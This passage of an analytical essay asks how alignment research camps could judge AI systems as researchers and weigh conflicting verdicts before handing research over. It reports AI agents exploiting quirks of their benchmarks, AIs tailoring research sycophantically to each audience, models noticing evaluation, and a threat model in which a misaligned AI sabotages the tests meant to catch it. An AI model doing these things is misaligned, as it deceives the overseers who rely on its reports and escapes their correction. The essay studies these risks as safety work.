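Kirgis and colleagues describe two AI systems that have satisfied reviewers who had no part in building them. In 2025 the company Sakana entered three manuscripts by its AI Scientist-v2 in double-blind review at a workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it by prior agreement. The same year the company Intology reported that the main ACL conference on language research had accepted a paper by its system Zochi. Zochi's result is more impressive, since main conferences are usually harder to get into than workshops, but it is harder to know how much of it to credit to the AI because people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

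An acceptance is weak evidence of research ability unless the developer also reports the rejections. If a system's papers each had a 20% chance of acceptance, ten submissions would give it an 89% chance of at least one success. Sakana disclosed that one of three manuscripts had passed, which is more useful than reporting the acceptance alone. But given how much the two NeurIPS committees disagreed, one success could easily be luck.

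### What the companies say about their own systems

In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI didn't mention this in the 81-page system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and risks.

The companies made broader claims in September. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. According to an index of research automation that Anthropic published, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic noted that its own models had made the ratings.

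The developer made these certifications itself. A company sees far more of its models' work than any reviewer does, including the failures, so its opinion is some evidence of their ability. But it also sells the models, and outsiders can't repeat its measurements. The claims aren't specifically about alignment, either. An agent could lead much of the work on making models faster and still be unable to tell whether a model is honest.

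### Explaining neurons and auditing models

In 2023 OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 could do a basic interpretability task. GPT-4 read passages along with the activity of one neuron in an older model, GPT-2, and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. It then used only the explanation to guess how active the neuron would be on each word of other passages. The researchers compared these guesses with the real activity, and most explanations scored poorly.

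Even a high score would have shown only that an explanation predicts when the neuron is active, which is weaker evidence than the causal test interpretability researchers prefer. GPT-4 also wrote the explanations as well as making the guesses, so a vague phrase that suited GPT-4 could have scored well without helping a person.

In 2025, Anthropic had AI agents look for the hidden objective in a model that four human teams had already investigated. A single agent usually failed to find it, but the agents did better when Anthropic combined the findings of many investigations. Anthropic had built the agents and set the task, but because the answer was known, the results didn't depend on its opinion of the agents' reasoning.

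Chen and colleagues found that agents trying to make models resist jailbreaks used an interpretability result without being asked to. The agents combined ordinary safety training with edits to a direction in a model's internal numerical values that controls whether it refuses requests. But the tests measured only the model's behaviour, so an agent could do well without explaining anything about the network. An interpretability researcher could reasonably accept that the edit worked without crediting the agent with understanding why.

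### AI-assisted proofs

Mathematicians outside alignment research have praised an AI system more highly than any of the three camps has. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, experts called the method "clever" and "elegant", and the field's top journal would probably have published the proof if humans had produced it alone. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the proof the first historically significant one from an AI model, though human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. OpenAI released the experts' comments with its announcement, but any mathematician with the right training could check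 the proof.

Agent foundations researchers can judge an AI's proof in the same way, and they have begun to do so in work on natural latents, a concept that John Wentworth and David Lorell study. A natural latent is information that accounts for the connection between the parts of a system and that you can recover from any one part. Suppose you toss a bent coin thousands of times and divide the tosses into two halves. The coin's bias is all that connects the halves, and you can estimate it from either one. The researchers want to prove that whenever a system has a natural latent with some randomness in it, it also has one that is nearly as good and that you can calculate exactly from the data.

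In 2025 they published a step towards this proof, but it was wrong. Lorell (2025) reports that Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed them the mistake about six weeks later, and gives a new proof that measures error differently. They proved another step with help from a language model, after an evening of exchanges with it. Other contributors then worked on the constant that limits how much worse the second latent can be. One said that Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, had reduced it to 698. The constant is now below 7. The proof of this combines several people's work, and they have checked it in Lean, a program for verifying formal proofs.

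Lean is well suited to checking such a proof because it verifies every step, whoever wrote it. It would also have caught the kind of mistake that went unnoticed for six weeks. But the people had already chosen the definitions and the conjecture, which the camp finds hardest to check. There seems to be no published case of the camp adopting a concept that an AI system invented.

LessWrong's index of agent foundations posts includes a question from March 2026 about using AI in the field, but few of its titles are about this. One likely reason is that the camp has no score that an AI agent could try to improve. It also has few researchers who can judge the results. A team of agents could produce 150 proposed definitions of agency in two days, and those researchers might need longer to read them than to write new ones themselves.

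### Forum rules on machine-written posts

The rules of LessWrong, where much agent foundations work appears, also make it difficult for an AI to get credit in its own name. An AI agent may write and submit a post as a coauthor, but the main author must be a person with an existing account who has put substantial thought and time into the post and vouches for it. As an exception, an AI may post alone if it has information that isn't widely known and good reason to believe that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future. This applies even if somebody wants the information kept secret.

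A later LessWrong policy requires all users, including established ones, to put any text that a language model wrote or substantially edited into a block labelled with the model's name. The site automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold on its detector of AI writing. The moderators explain that a post is a kind of testimony. Readers want to know what the author believes and to be able to ask why, and an author can't properly answer for a sentence she didn't write and may not agree with.

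That reason is unrelated to the quality of an AI's ideas. A person who writes the text herself doesn't have to label facts or arguments that an AI helped her find. The rule also exempts code, presumably including proofs written in Lean. So the lack of AI authors on the site is poor evidence that AI systems contributed little to the research.

Neel Nanda objected to the policy because he dictates many of his posts, has Google's Gemini turn the recordings into drafts, and edits the results. He said he had substantial help from language models with several widely read posts, including the one that argued for pragmatic interpretability. The moderators replied that those posts were fine, since he stood behind their content. Another commenter proposed letting AI agents post under their own names and earn votes, which would have produced a public record of how readers rated their work.

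The AI Alignment Forum shares its posts with LessWrong, so these rules presumably apply there too. Its members also curate posts, so a machine-written post would need a human supporter.

The table lists the main cases, including the one in which the judges refused credit.

| System | Task | Certifier | Standard | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 | Reduce ten alignment failures | Researchers at or funded by Anthropic | Benchmarks, a hidden test and behavioural audits | Low, but others can rerun the tests |
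| Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents | Train a strong model with a weaker one's supervision | Researchers at or funded by Anthropic | Performance of the trained model | Low |
| A3 | Correct safety failures | Its builders | Rate of failures | Low |
| Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 | Answer two open research questions | Authors of unpublished papers on the same questions, who refused credit | Conference review | Fairly high, but the judges knew an AI had written the papers and co-wrote the study |
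| AI Scientist-v2 | Write three workshop papers | ICLR workshop reviewers, who passed one | Workshop acceptance | High |
| Zochi | Write a conference paper | ACL reviewers | Main conference acceptance | High, but people helped with the paper |
| OpenAI's "research intern" and Anthropic's Claude | The companies' own research | The developers | Internal measurements | None |
| GPT-4 | Explain neurons in GPT-2 | OpenAI | Match between predicted and real activity | Low |
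| Anthropic's auditing agents | Find a model's hidden objective | Anthropic | An answer the organisers knew | Low, but the answer was fixed in advance |
| An internal OpenAI model | Disprove a conjecture in geometry | Mathematicians | A valid and important proof | High |
| Claude Fable and other language models | Help with proofs about natural latents | Agent foundations researchers, with Lean for some proofs | A valid proof | Fairly high, but the judges had also used the models |

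## Could an AI credited by one camp win recognition from the others?

None of the AI systems in the table has won credit from all three camps, and there seems to be no published case of one camp judging AI research that impressed another. The head of the AI company lacks this evidence too. Her model has a good record with experimentalists, and she wants to know whether the other camps could come to trust it.

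In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets the goal of building AI systems that safely do alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. But people disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so he also asks, "top-human-expert alignment research according to who?" He notes that someone could ask the same about physics, since some people think the earth is flat. In alignment, though, the people who disagree include many of those with the best claim to be experts.

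A camp could recognise an AI in a limited way by accepting one of its proofs or experiments. Handing research over to the AI requires more, because people would also rely on its judgement about which problems matter and whether a method is safe.

### Why one camp's AI may not impress another

An AI system tends to learn the taste of whoever grades it. If experimentalists score its answers during training, it will learn to include baselines and controls. It will learn much less about which definitions of agency a theorist would find promising, because nobody rewards it for proposing them.

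The weak-to-strong experiment that Anthropic reported in April 2026 shows how closely research can fit a particular measure. A method scored 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it did as well as it could. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in a week, and nine AI agents reached 0.97 after five more days. The agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which they had worked on. But when Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic had tested only one method, but concluded that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

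More varied grading might help. Chen and colleagues had agents improve a model's benchmark scores, and the gains generalised when the agents worked on several benchmarks at once but not when they worked on only one. A developer could similarly ask all three camps to grade the AI's research, but this might also reward the AI for working out which camp is reading.

Better solutions to a problem won't persuade a camp that doubts the problem is important. John Wentworth, in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), wrote that anyone who hopes to hand over the alignment of smarter-than-human AI needs expertise in that task, and not just in "hacky tricks" that most people expect to stop working. A theorist who sees today's safety training as one of those tricks would learn little from an AI that invented a hundred more, and an experimentalist might be just as unmoved by a hundred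 theorems about idealised agents.

People can recognise skill at a problem they don't care about. Carlsmith observes that analytic philosophers agree reasonably well on what makes an objection forceful, even when they disagree about the big questions. An experimentalist who considers agent foundations a dead end could see that the AI had found a hole in a proof, and consider it clever, without having to trust its choice of problems.

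AI graders make the problem worse because they can make a camp's judgement circular. A camp rates some research, and a developer trains an AI grader to predict those ratings, then uses the grader's scores to train an AI researcher. The camp then admires the AI researcher's work. Because the AI researcher was trained to win the camp's approval, that approval is not the new judgement it appears to be.

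In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues add that this kind of training leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 papers (the numbers here are invented). In 300, it makes a mistake that the camp's reviewers catch 95% of the time, and in 50, it makes one that they catch only 10% of the time. The other 650 are sound, and the reviewers accept them all.

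| | Papers written | Papers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 650 | 650 |
| Mistake that reviewers usually catch | 300 | 15 |
| Mistake that reviewers usually miss | 50 | 45 |

The review cuts the share of flawed papers from 35% to about 8%. But the mistake that reviewers usually miss now accounts for three-quarters of the flawed papers, up from one in seven. If the developer trains the next model to write papers like the accepted ones, the camp will see a large improvement and have little chance of noticing what is still wrong. Reviewers from another camp might notice the mistake if they don't share the blind spot.

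Bowkis and colleagues also imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model isn't scheming. If all ten depend on the same theory about why models behave as they do, an error in that theory could undermine them all. Someone who counted them as ten independent pieces of evidence would be far too confident. People in a single camp could easily make this mistake, because they may not think of the theory as an assumption.

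The benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used avoid the circularity, but only for the measured result. People still have to choose a benchmark, and a theorist who thinks it measures the wrong thing has no reason to accept the score.

### Why it might succeed anyway

A language model can learn from the published work of all three camps, which would take a person years to read. It might notice that a theorem about agents implies something experimentalists could test, or that a circuit in a real network violates one of the theorem's assumptions. It could also explain each camp's work in another's vocabulary, much as a person with interactional expertise can.

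But knowing a literature is different from adding to it. The agents that failed on the two open research questions surveyed the relevant work competently but then gave up on their best ideas too early. Carlsmith also warns that alignment is a young field, with few examples of good research to learn from and few experts to give feedback. The shortage is probably worst in agent foundations, where a few people work on each agenda and much of their judgement about what to study is unwritten.

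An AI also has no career in any camp, whereas a person who decides that her camp's main method doesn't work may lose colleagues, funding and years of reputation. A theorist might therefore trust an AI's criticism of the empirical camp's favourite method more than a rival theorist's. However, the company that built the AI has an interest in the outcome. If it rewarded the AI for pleasing experimentalists, the AI could be as partial as someone whose salary depends on them.

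An AI's most practical advantage is the amount of work it can do. Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run. At that price, each camp could set the AI its own problems, including some the camp has solved but not published, instead of judging whatever the developer chose to submit. Anthropic suggests that volume might even make up for a lack of research taste, because agents could try many ideas that an experienced researcher would dismiss. The main difficulty would then be evaluating the results.

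A small camp would feel this difficulty most. Lermen's *Where does the race to automate AI research end?* (2026) gives the breakdown of oversight at scale as one reason automating AI research is dangerous. A camp could protect itself by setting ten problems and reading one answer to each, without letting the developer pick the best of many attempts.

### Is it easier to check research than to do it?

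These arguments depend on whether a camp can judge work it couldn't have produced. Jan Leike of Anthropic thinks it often can. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he gives the example of a large program written by an AI. People are bad at finding bugs, but if a second AI points to a possible bug, a person can tell much more easily whether it is real. He calls the general principle "evaluation is easier than generation".

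Leike's essay *Alignment is not solved* applies this to automated research. He argues that people need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well, but they don't need to align a superintelligence themselves. He says they will be able to read and understand a human-level researcher's work because alignment research is their own field. According to Leike, Claude models since Sonnet 3.7 have passed the research brainstorming interview that Anthropic's alignment team uses.

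He admits that his team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks that have no clear measure of success. But he says that several areas of alignment research do have such measures, and that in others researchers could write a scoring guide and revise it until an AI found it hard to cheat. He adds that decisions requiring taste take up only a small fraction of his team's time. Those decisions may still matter more than the time spent on them suggests, because choosing the wrong question can waste a week of good experiments. His claim that people will understand the AI's work is also most plausible for work in their own camp. If an AI passed Anthropic's interview, a theorist would learn mainly what Anthropic looks for.

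A reader of the essay replied that people can trust human science because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. If one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of the research, the same subtle mistake could appear everywhere with nobody independent to catch it. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* objects to the whole plan, arguing that companies are admitting they can't solve the problem and proposing to rely instead on a technique nobody has ever used.

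Wentworth's objection is about the people giving the instructions. He begins with a comedy sketch where a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The client doesn't know enough to see that the request makes no sense, or to tell a good expert from someone who promises to do it. Wentworth thinks people who hand alignment research to an AI would be in the same position, and that making the AI a better expert wouldn't help much.

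In Wentworth's main example, somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan. An interpretability researcher looks inside the model and correctly reports that it is only predicting what text would follow the question. The researcher's boss correctly concludes that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, but wrongly infers that its answer can be trusted, when the model never assessed the plan. Wentworth expects real failures to be subtler than this. They would also be hard to fix by trial and error, because the people involved wouldn't know that anything had gone wrong. He advises learning as much as possible about aligning very capable systems before asking an AI to do it, since even partial understanding makes such mistakes less likely.

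A later reviewer of Wentworth's post accepts much of this but thinks it underrates how much easier it is to understand an idea than to invent one. If people couldn't recognise a good idea they hadn't thought of, even someone who had solved alignment would fail to convince them. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth guessed that most of his disagreement with Paul Christiano about AI comes from Christiano's belief that solutions are generally easy to verify.

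Eliezer Yudkowsky is more pessimistic. Carlsmith quotes him as saying that he and Christiano have both argued honestly for about ten years, and that listeners still can't tell who is right. Yudkowsky expects them to do worse with an AI that might be lying. He makes an exception for interpretability, whose results he thinks people can see and verify. He doesn't think a mathematical proof would solve the problem, because anyone who could state the theorem that guarantees a safe system would already have done nearly all the work. If the AI supplied the theorem, people would have to trust its explanation of what the theorem means.

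Carlsmith takes a position between Leike's and Yudkowsky's by separating alignment research according to how people can evaluate it. Empirical research makes predictions that experiments can test, while people can evaluate conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it. He counts the choice of definitions as conceptual, but not proofs, and his examples of conceptual research include the paper on logical induction.

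He is fairly optimistic about automating empirical research and wants to use that automation to find better ways of judging conceptual research. For instance, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialties can use the AI to reproduce them. They could also hide subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether an AI helps people find the ones they had missed. If this works, an AI first credited by the empirical camp could help create the methods other camps later use to judge it.

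Critics doubt that the other camps would recognise such an AI. A LessWrong commenter replying to *Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that research on making AI more capable eventually has an outside measure, such as revenue, while only human judgement, which may be faulty, can evaluate alignment. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when researchers break a hard question into easier ones, experts may still disagree about the easier ones. For example, they might disagree about how relevant an experiment on a specially built model is to whether the next system will scheme. The camps already disagree about questions like this, but breaking up the problem would at least show them exactly where they disagree.

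Leike's bug example works because someone can run the program and see it fail, which isn't possible for a claim about a system that doesn't exist yet. An AI should therefore find it much easier to win recognition from other camps for a valid proof, a measured effect or a causal test than for its opinion about how far those results will apply to future systems.

### Three endorsements from one skilled writer

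Approval from all three camps would be strong evidence if the approvals were independent, but an AI can tailor its work to each audience. It could stress measured results to experimentalists and admit to theorists that such results prove little. Carlsmith defines sycophancy in research as content that plays to the biases and flaws of the evaluation process. An AI can do this without planning to deceive anyone. If training rewards it whenever a reader approves, it will tend to learn what each kind of reader approves of. A reader commenting on Leike's earlier proposal, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, objected that optimising for strategies that look promising to a reviewer also encourages strategies that fool the reviewer.

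Tailoring work to each panel can make the panels' approvals much weaker evidence that the work is sound. Suppose each panel is as reliable as expert X in the earlier example, approving 80% of sound research and 20% of unsound research. Three independent approvals then raise the probability that the work is sound from 50% to over 98%. If the AI's tailoring leads each panel to approve 90% of sound research and 70% of unsound research, three approvals raise the probability only to 68%.

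Some tailoring to an audience is harmless. A good teacher can explain the same result differently to a mathematician and an engineer without being dishonest, but she shouldn't give them contradictory answers about whether a bridge is safe.

### Putting one question to three panels

The head of the company could test for this by having the AI answer the same question before each panel and comparing the positions it commits to. The camps should disagree on the question, so that a straight answer should disappoint at least one panel. One example is whether the training method will keep a model honest once the model is more capable than the people supervising it.

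Each panel would ask the question in its own vocabulary and say what it thinks, since an AI can't tailor its answer without some sign of who is listening. A separate copy of the AI would face each panel, with no record of the other conversations. The panels would insist on four commitments:

- the probability that the method works on a model of a stated, higher level of ability
- the assumption most likely to be wrong
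- a result that would change the probability, and by how much
- the project that should get the next grant

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so each panel should ask several fresh copies. Suppose each panel asks ten copies, and their answers typically differ from that panel's average by about five percentage points. If the average probability is 80% when the experimentalists ask and 35% when the theorists ask, the AI is telling people what they want to hear. Averages of 61% and 58% could easily differ by chance.

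An answer might change for the innocent reason that the theorists raised an objection the AI hadn't considered. To check, someone should put the same objection to the copies facing the other panels. The AI was responding to the argument if the objection lowers their estimates too, and to the theorists if it doesn't.

Comparing commitments can be used on questions that still divide the camps because, unlike the sycophancy tests that Chen and colleagues used, it doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer.

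For the same reason, the comparison can't show that an answer is right. An AI would pass if it confidently gave everyone the same wrong probability, or if it had learned to behave consistently whenever it recognised a test. Leike reports early signs that models notice when people are evaluating them, and says that Anthropic removed a set of training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to do so. Hiding the comparison among ordinary consultations would therefore be safer than announcing it.

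### A theorem, a training method and a mechanism

Suppose the head of the company sends three pieces of her AI's work to three panels. All three pieces concern a method that asks a model the same question in many different ways and rewards it when its answers agree. The method is meant to make models honest, because a false story is harder to keep consistent.

The agent foundations panel gets a theorem that idealised agents earn the most reward by telling the truth if they can't predict which of their answers the trainers will compare, but that if they can predict this, they do better by lying wherever nobody will check. The empirical panel gets the training method, with results from several models. The interpretability panel gets an explanation of how the trained networks produce honest answers. The explanation identifies a group of components that carry what the network represents as true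 into its reply, and includes the results of switching them off.

| Panels that accept their piece | What this would show | What it wouldn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical only | The method reduces measured deception in the models tested | Why it works, or whether it would work on a more capable model |
| Empirical and interpretability | A known mechanism also helps to produce the honest answers in those models | Whether a more capable model would keep the mechanism |
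| Agent foundations only | The proof is valid, and theorists find its definitions useful | Whether any real network meets the theorem's conditions |
| Agent foundations and empirical | The theory and the measurements point the same way | Whether the method works for the reason the theorem gives |
| All three | The AI can satisfy three different standards | Whether the three pieces fit together, or whether the AI's wider judgement is good |
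| None | The work falls short of every standard the panels use | Whether the idea behind it is wrong |

The first two patterns seem most likely today, given where AI systems have earned credit. In either case, the head of the company should ask the theorists why they rejected the theorem. If they found a mistake in the proof, the AI has failed by a standard that all three camps accept, and she should trust its other work a little less. If they accept the proof but think the theorem's definition of honesty misses the point, she has learned more about the dispute between the camps than about the AI's skill.

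She should also let every panel read all three pieces. If experimentalists admired the theorem but theorists thought it was empty, that would be a bad sign, because the AI would be persuading mainly the people least able to check its work. It would be much less worrying if theorists accepted the theorem and experimentalists were indifferent to it.

Even if every panel accepts its own piece, the three pieces might be largely unrelated. The networks might be honest for some reason outside the theorem. To test this, researchers could train a network that can predict which of its answers they will compare. If the theorem describes real networks, this one should lie more in the answers that won't be compared, and the components that carry the truth into its replies should have less effect on those answers. The AI would have to give all three panels the same two predictions before training began.

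If both predictions came true, each camp would have a reason to take the other two pieces seriously, because the theorem would have predicted a measured failure and a change inside the network. If the network stayed honest, the method might still be useful, but the theorem wouldn't explain why.

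## How should conflicting verdicts on an AI be weighed?

Suppose the empirical and interpretability panels certify the AI as an expert and the agent foundations panel refuses. The head of the company, or a regulator or funder in her place, could use any of four rules:

- follow the camp she already trusts
- hand research over if most of the camps approve
- hand it over only if they all approve
- rely on each camp only for its own questions

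This AI passes under majority rule and fails under unanimity. If she follows one camp, the result depends on which one. She can't apply the last rule until she decides which questions matter.

### What three verdicts are worth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that she initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the AI is an expert, meaning that its judgement about alignment is good enough to rely on. Suppose also that each camp certifies 80% of true experts and 40% of other systems, and that the camps reach their verdicts independently.

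A 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7. By Bayes's rule, each approval doubles the odds (80 ÷ 40) and each refusal cuts them to a third (20 ÷ 60).

| Verdicts | Calculation | Odds | Chance that the AI is an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three approvals | 3/7 × 2 × 2 × 2 | 24 to 7 | 77% |
| Three approvals that rest on the same evidence | 3/7 × 2 | 6 to 7 | 46% |
| Two approvals and one refusal | 3/7 × 2 × 2 × 1/3 | 4 to 7 | 36% |
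| One approval and two refusals | 3/7 × 2 × 1/3 × 1/3 | 2 to 21 | 9% |

Two approvals and one refusal barely change her 30% estimate. These camps approve many systems that aren't experts and seldom refuse one that is, so a refusal is stronger evidence than an approval.

The second row is Goldman's guru case, in which the followers' agreement with the guru adds nothing. Real panels would probably fall somewhere between the first two rows. Suppose that half the time all three panels rely on the same evidence and vote together, and otherwise they judge independently. They would then unanimously approve 66% of experts and 23% of other systems, and three approvals would raise the chance that a system is an expert to only 55%. *More, better or different?* (2024), a paper on the mathematics of juries, finds that positive correlations between votes generally lower the accuracy that a majority can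 guarantee. It also discusses whether choosing jurors with different moral outlooks would reduce these correlations. Choosing panels from different camps might reduce them for the head of the company, but not if all the panels work from one set of results that the developer selected.

### Which mistake costs more

To compare the rules, imagine 1,000 AI systems, of which 300 are experts. All three camps approve an expert 51% of the time (0.8³), and exactly two do 38% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so a majority approves about 90% of experts. The same calculation for the 700 non-experts gives 6% + 29% = 35%.

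| Rule | Experts approved, out of 300 | Others approved, out of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| One trusted camp | 240 (80%) | 280 (40%) |
| Majority | 269 (90%) | 246 (35%) |
| Unanimity | 154 (51%) | 45 (6%) |

A majority of camps is better than a single camp at both accepting experts and rejecting non-experts. A researcher would need a reason to think her favourite camp is much more accurate than the others before following it alone. Even so, nearly half of the systems that a majority approves aren't experts. Requiring unanimity lets through far fewer non-experts, but it also rejects about half of the real experts.

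Her choice depends on how bad each mistake is. If a wrong handoff is C times as bad as turning away an expert, she should hand research over only when the odds that the AI is an expert are better than C to 1. With two approvals and a refusal, C would have to be below 4/7, which means a wrong handoff would have to be the smaller mistake. With three approvals, C would have to be below about 3.4. If she thinks a wrong handoff is ten times as bad, even unanimous approval isn't enough, and she needs panels that certify only about 28% of non-experts instead of 40%. If it is a hundred times as bad, they would have to certify only about 13%.

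There are reasons to think C is large. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, describes a "misalignment cycle". If an AI with bad aims ran a company's research, it could train its successors to share those aims and sabotage the tests that would reveal them, and each generation would be more capable than the last.

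Refusing an expert is risky too. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan for a careful AI company with a lead of one to twelve months over its competitors. The company would stop making its AIs generally more capable once they could take over safety work, spend most of the lead making them trustworthy, and hand over while some of the lead remains. If it waits longer, a less careful competitor may overtake it. Even with this plan, AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome, according to the roadmap. A commenter on Daniel Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026) similarly says it may be right to give up control despite a serious chance that the AIs are scheming, because the alternatives are worse.

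This argument could justify a handoff at almost any odds, and the company estimating how bad falling behind would be also wants to stay ahead. A regulator given the same three verdicts might set C much higher.

C would be lower if people could undo a handoff. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that the chance of AIs handing decisions back is high enough that people should keep their own institutions for making them. That is a good reason to begin with work that people can easily take back. Being able to undo a handoff is less reassuring if the misalignment cycle has started, because people may not notice that there is anything to undo.

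### When a camp's vote isn't its honest opinion

The figures assume that each camp votes on its own evidence, an assumption the Marquis de Condorcet also made when he analysed majority voting in 1785. According to *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (2024), later researchers pointed out that jurors often have an incentive to vote differently. In 1998 Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed that requiring a unanimous verdict can make a large jury more likely to convict an innocent person.

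Something similar could happen with the camps. Under unanimity, a panel's refusal changes the outcome only if the other two panels approve. A panel that has found a fault can therefore reason as if they had approved, and it would then put the chance that the AI is an expert at 36%. If the panel thinks one chance in three is good enough, it will approve despite the fault. If every panel reasons like this, the head of the company learns nothing from three approvals. She should ask the panels for the faults they found as well as their votes.

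*Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (2026) concludes that unanimity puts all the weight on the lowest signals, though it isn't a worse rule in general. For the head of the company, the result therefore depends on the least convinced camp, so it matters whether that camp can tell a good AI from a bad one. If the theorists would refuse any AI that can't explain why its methods work, she learns nothing from their refusal, and two approvals from the others give 63% instead of 36%. Unanimity would keep out every such AI for no good reason. She should find out what a camp has ever approved before she counts its refusal.

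*Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* also cites an argument that majority rule with a veto beats unanimity when members sometimes have private reasons to oppose one option. Camps that compete for money and jobs may have such reasons. She could let a majority decide but allow any camp to stop the handoff by pointing to a specific fault that the others can check.

### Rating the camps without taking sides

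Nobody has measured how many experts each camp would certify, so the head of the company would have to guess the 80% and the 40%. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2007) explains what to do with an adviser's opinion once you have rated her judgement, but not how to rate it. He calls that question huge, difficult and different for every subject.

Elga's answer is the "equal weight view". Suppose you and a friend watch a horse race, and you consider her as good a judge as you are. You think horse A won and she thinks horse B did. Elga says you should think you are both equally likely to be right. If you instead gave yourself a 70% chance each time you disagreed, then after 25 disagreements you would be about 98% sure that you had been right more often than she had. You would conclude that you were the better judge just because you had disagreed with her, without seeing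 any official results.

The head of the company could make this mistake in favor of a camp. If she assumes in every dispute that the experimentalists are probably right, she will come to believe that they have an excellent record against the theorists, even though no test has shown this. So following a trusted camp is only as justified as the original reason for trusting it.

Elga thinks you should rate an adviser by what you know about her apart from your own reasoning about the disputed question. With a multiplication problem this is easy, because you know how well she has done on others. But in his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants, and how important rights are. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these, so she doesn't consider Beth an equally good judge of abortion,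 and Elga's equal weight view doesn't require her to. If Ann set aside the whole group of questions, Elga says, she would lose so much of her outlook that she would have no definite opinion of Beth left, and his view would then give no definite advice.

An experimentalist who doubts the theorists' verdict on the AI probably also thinks they are wrong about how much experiments on today's models show and how likely an AI is to resist correction. The theorists have the same doubts about the experimentalist. If the head of the company sets these questions aside to be fair, she has little left to judge each camp's reliability by, but if she considers them, her ratings will reflect the answers she already believes.

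Elga's argument gives the head of the company more guidance where the disagreement is shallower. If Ann and Beth shared most of their outlook and differed only on abortion and a few related questions, he says, Ann might well have to give Beth's opinion serious weight. The camps agree about what makes a proof valid and why an experiment needs a baseline, so when one of them reports a gap in a proof or a missing control, the others can't dismiss it because of who found it. Elga also lets you consider the circumstances. If you know your friend can't think straight in hot weather, you can trust her less on a hot day. Likewise, the head of the company can discount a panel that had only two days to read the work, or whose members she employs, without taking a side between the camps.

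The camps may also disagree about the rule for combining verdicts. Experimentalists with two approvals in hand will favor majority voting, and theorists will want a veto. Elga (2010) concludes in *How to disagree about how to disagree* that a policy of always giving ground to advisers can give incoherent advice when the dispute is about how to respond to disagreement. He defends giving ground on many other matters, but not on that one. The head of the company would do better to choose her rule before the panels report than to renegotiate it afterward with whoever loses.

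### When "expert" means three different things

If each camp judges only whether the AI is an expert by that camp's own standards, the arithmetic fails because the verdicts are about different claims, and the figure of 36% is meaningless. Similarly, if one mechanic passes a car's engine, another passes its brakes and a third fails its steering, the two passes don't make the car safe to drive.

The fourth rule fits this case. Each camp answers its own question, and the head of the company combines the answers. Suppose she wants to know whether the AI's training method will keep the next, more capable model honest. She estimates from the experimentalists' report that the method has a 90% chance of working on present models. If it does work, she estimates from the interpretability report an 80% chance that it works through the mechanism the AI described. If that is also true, she accepts the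 theorists' 40% chance that the mechanism will survive in the next model. The chance that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 29%.

If she leaves out the theorists' question, the figure is 72%. Her choice of questions therefore affects the result more than most of the verdicts in the earlier table do. The camps disagree about whether the theorists' question is the one that matters for safety, and she can't divide the work among them without judging who is right, at least for this decision.

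She can give the AI less of the work, so that less depends on her decision. Redwood Research describes relying on AIs for some tasks while people keep checking or doing the rest. For instance, if an AI were safe to rely on for everything except strategic choices, people could keep making those. The AI in the example could run experiments on models no more capable than those already tested, where the theorists' question matters less. Redwood expects such arrangements to be temporary, because human work would soon be too slow to compete.

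*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) gives another reason to hand over less. It reports that even when a person and an AI have the same values and face the same problems, leaving every decision to the AI makes sense only if the person defers completely to the AI's expectations. Elga thinks complete deference to anyone is rarely reasonable. He follows his local weather forecaster about snow, but if she were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. Even approval from all three camps wouldn't justify deferring completely to an AI.

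### Whose approval do the proposals require?

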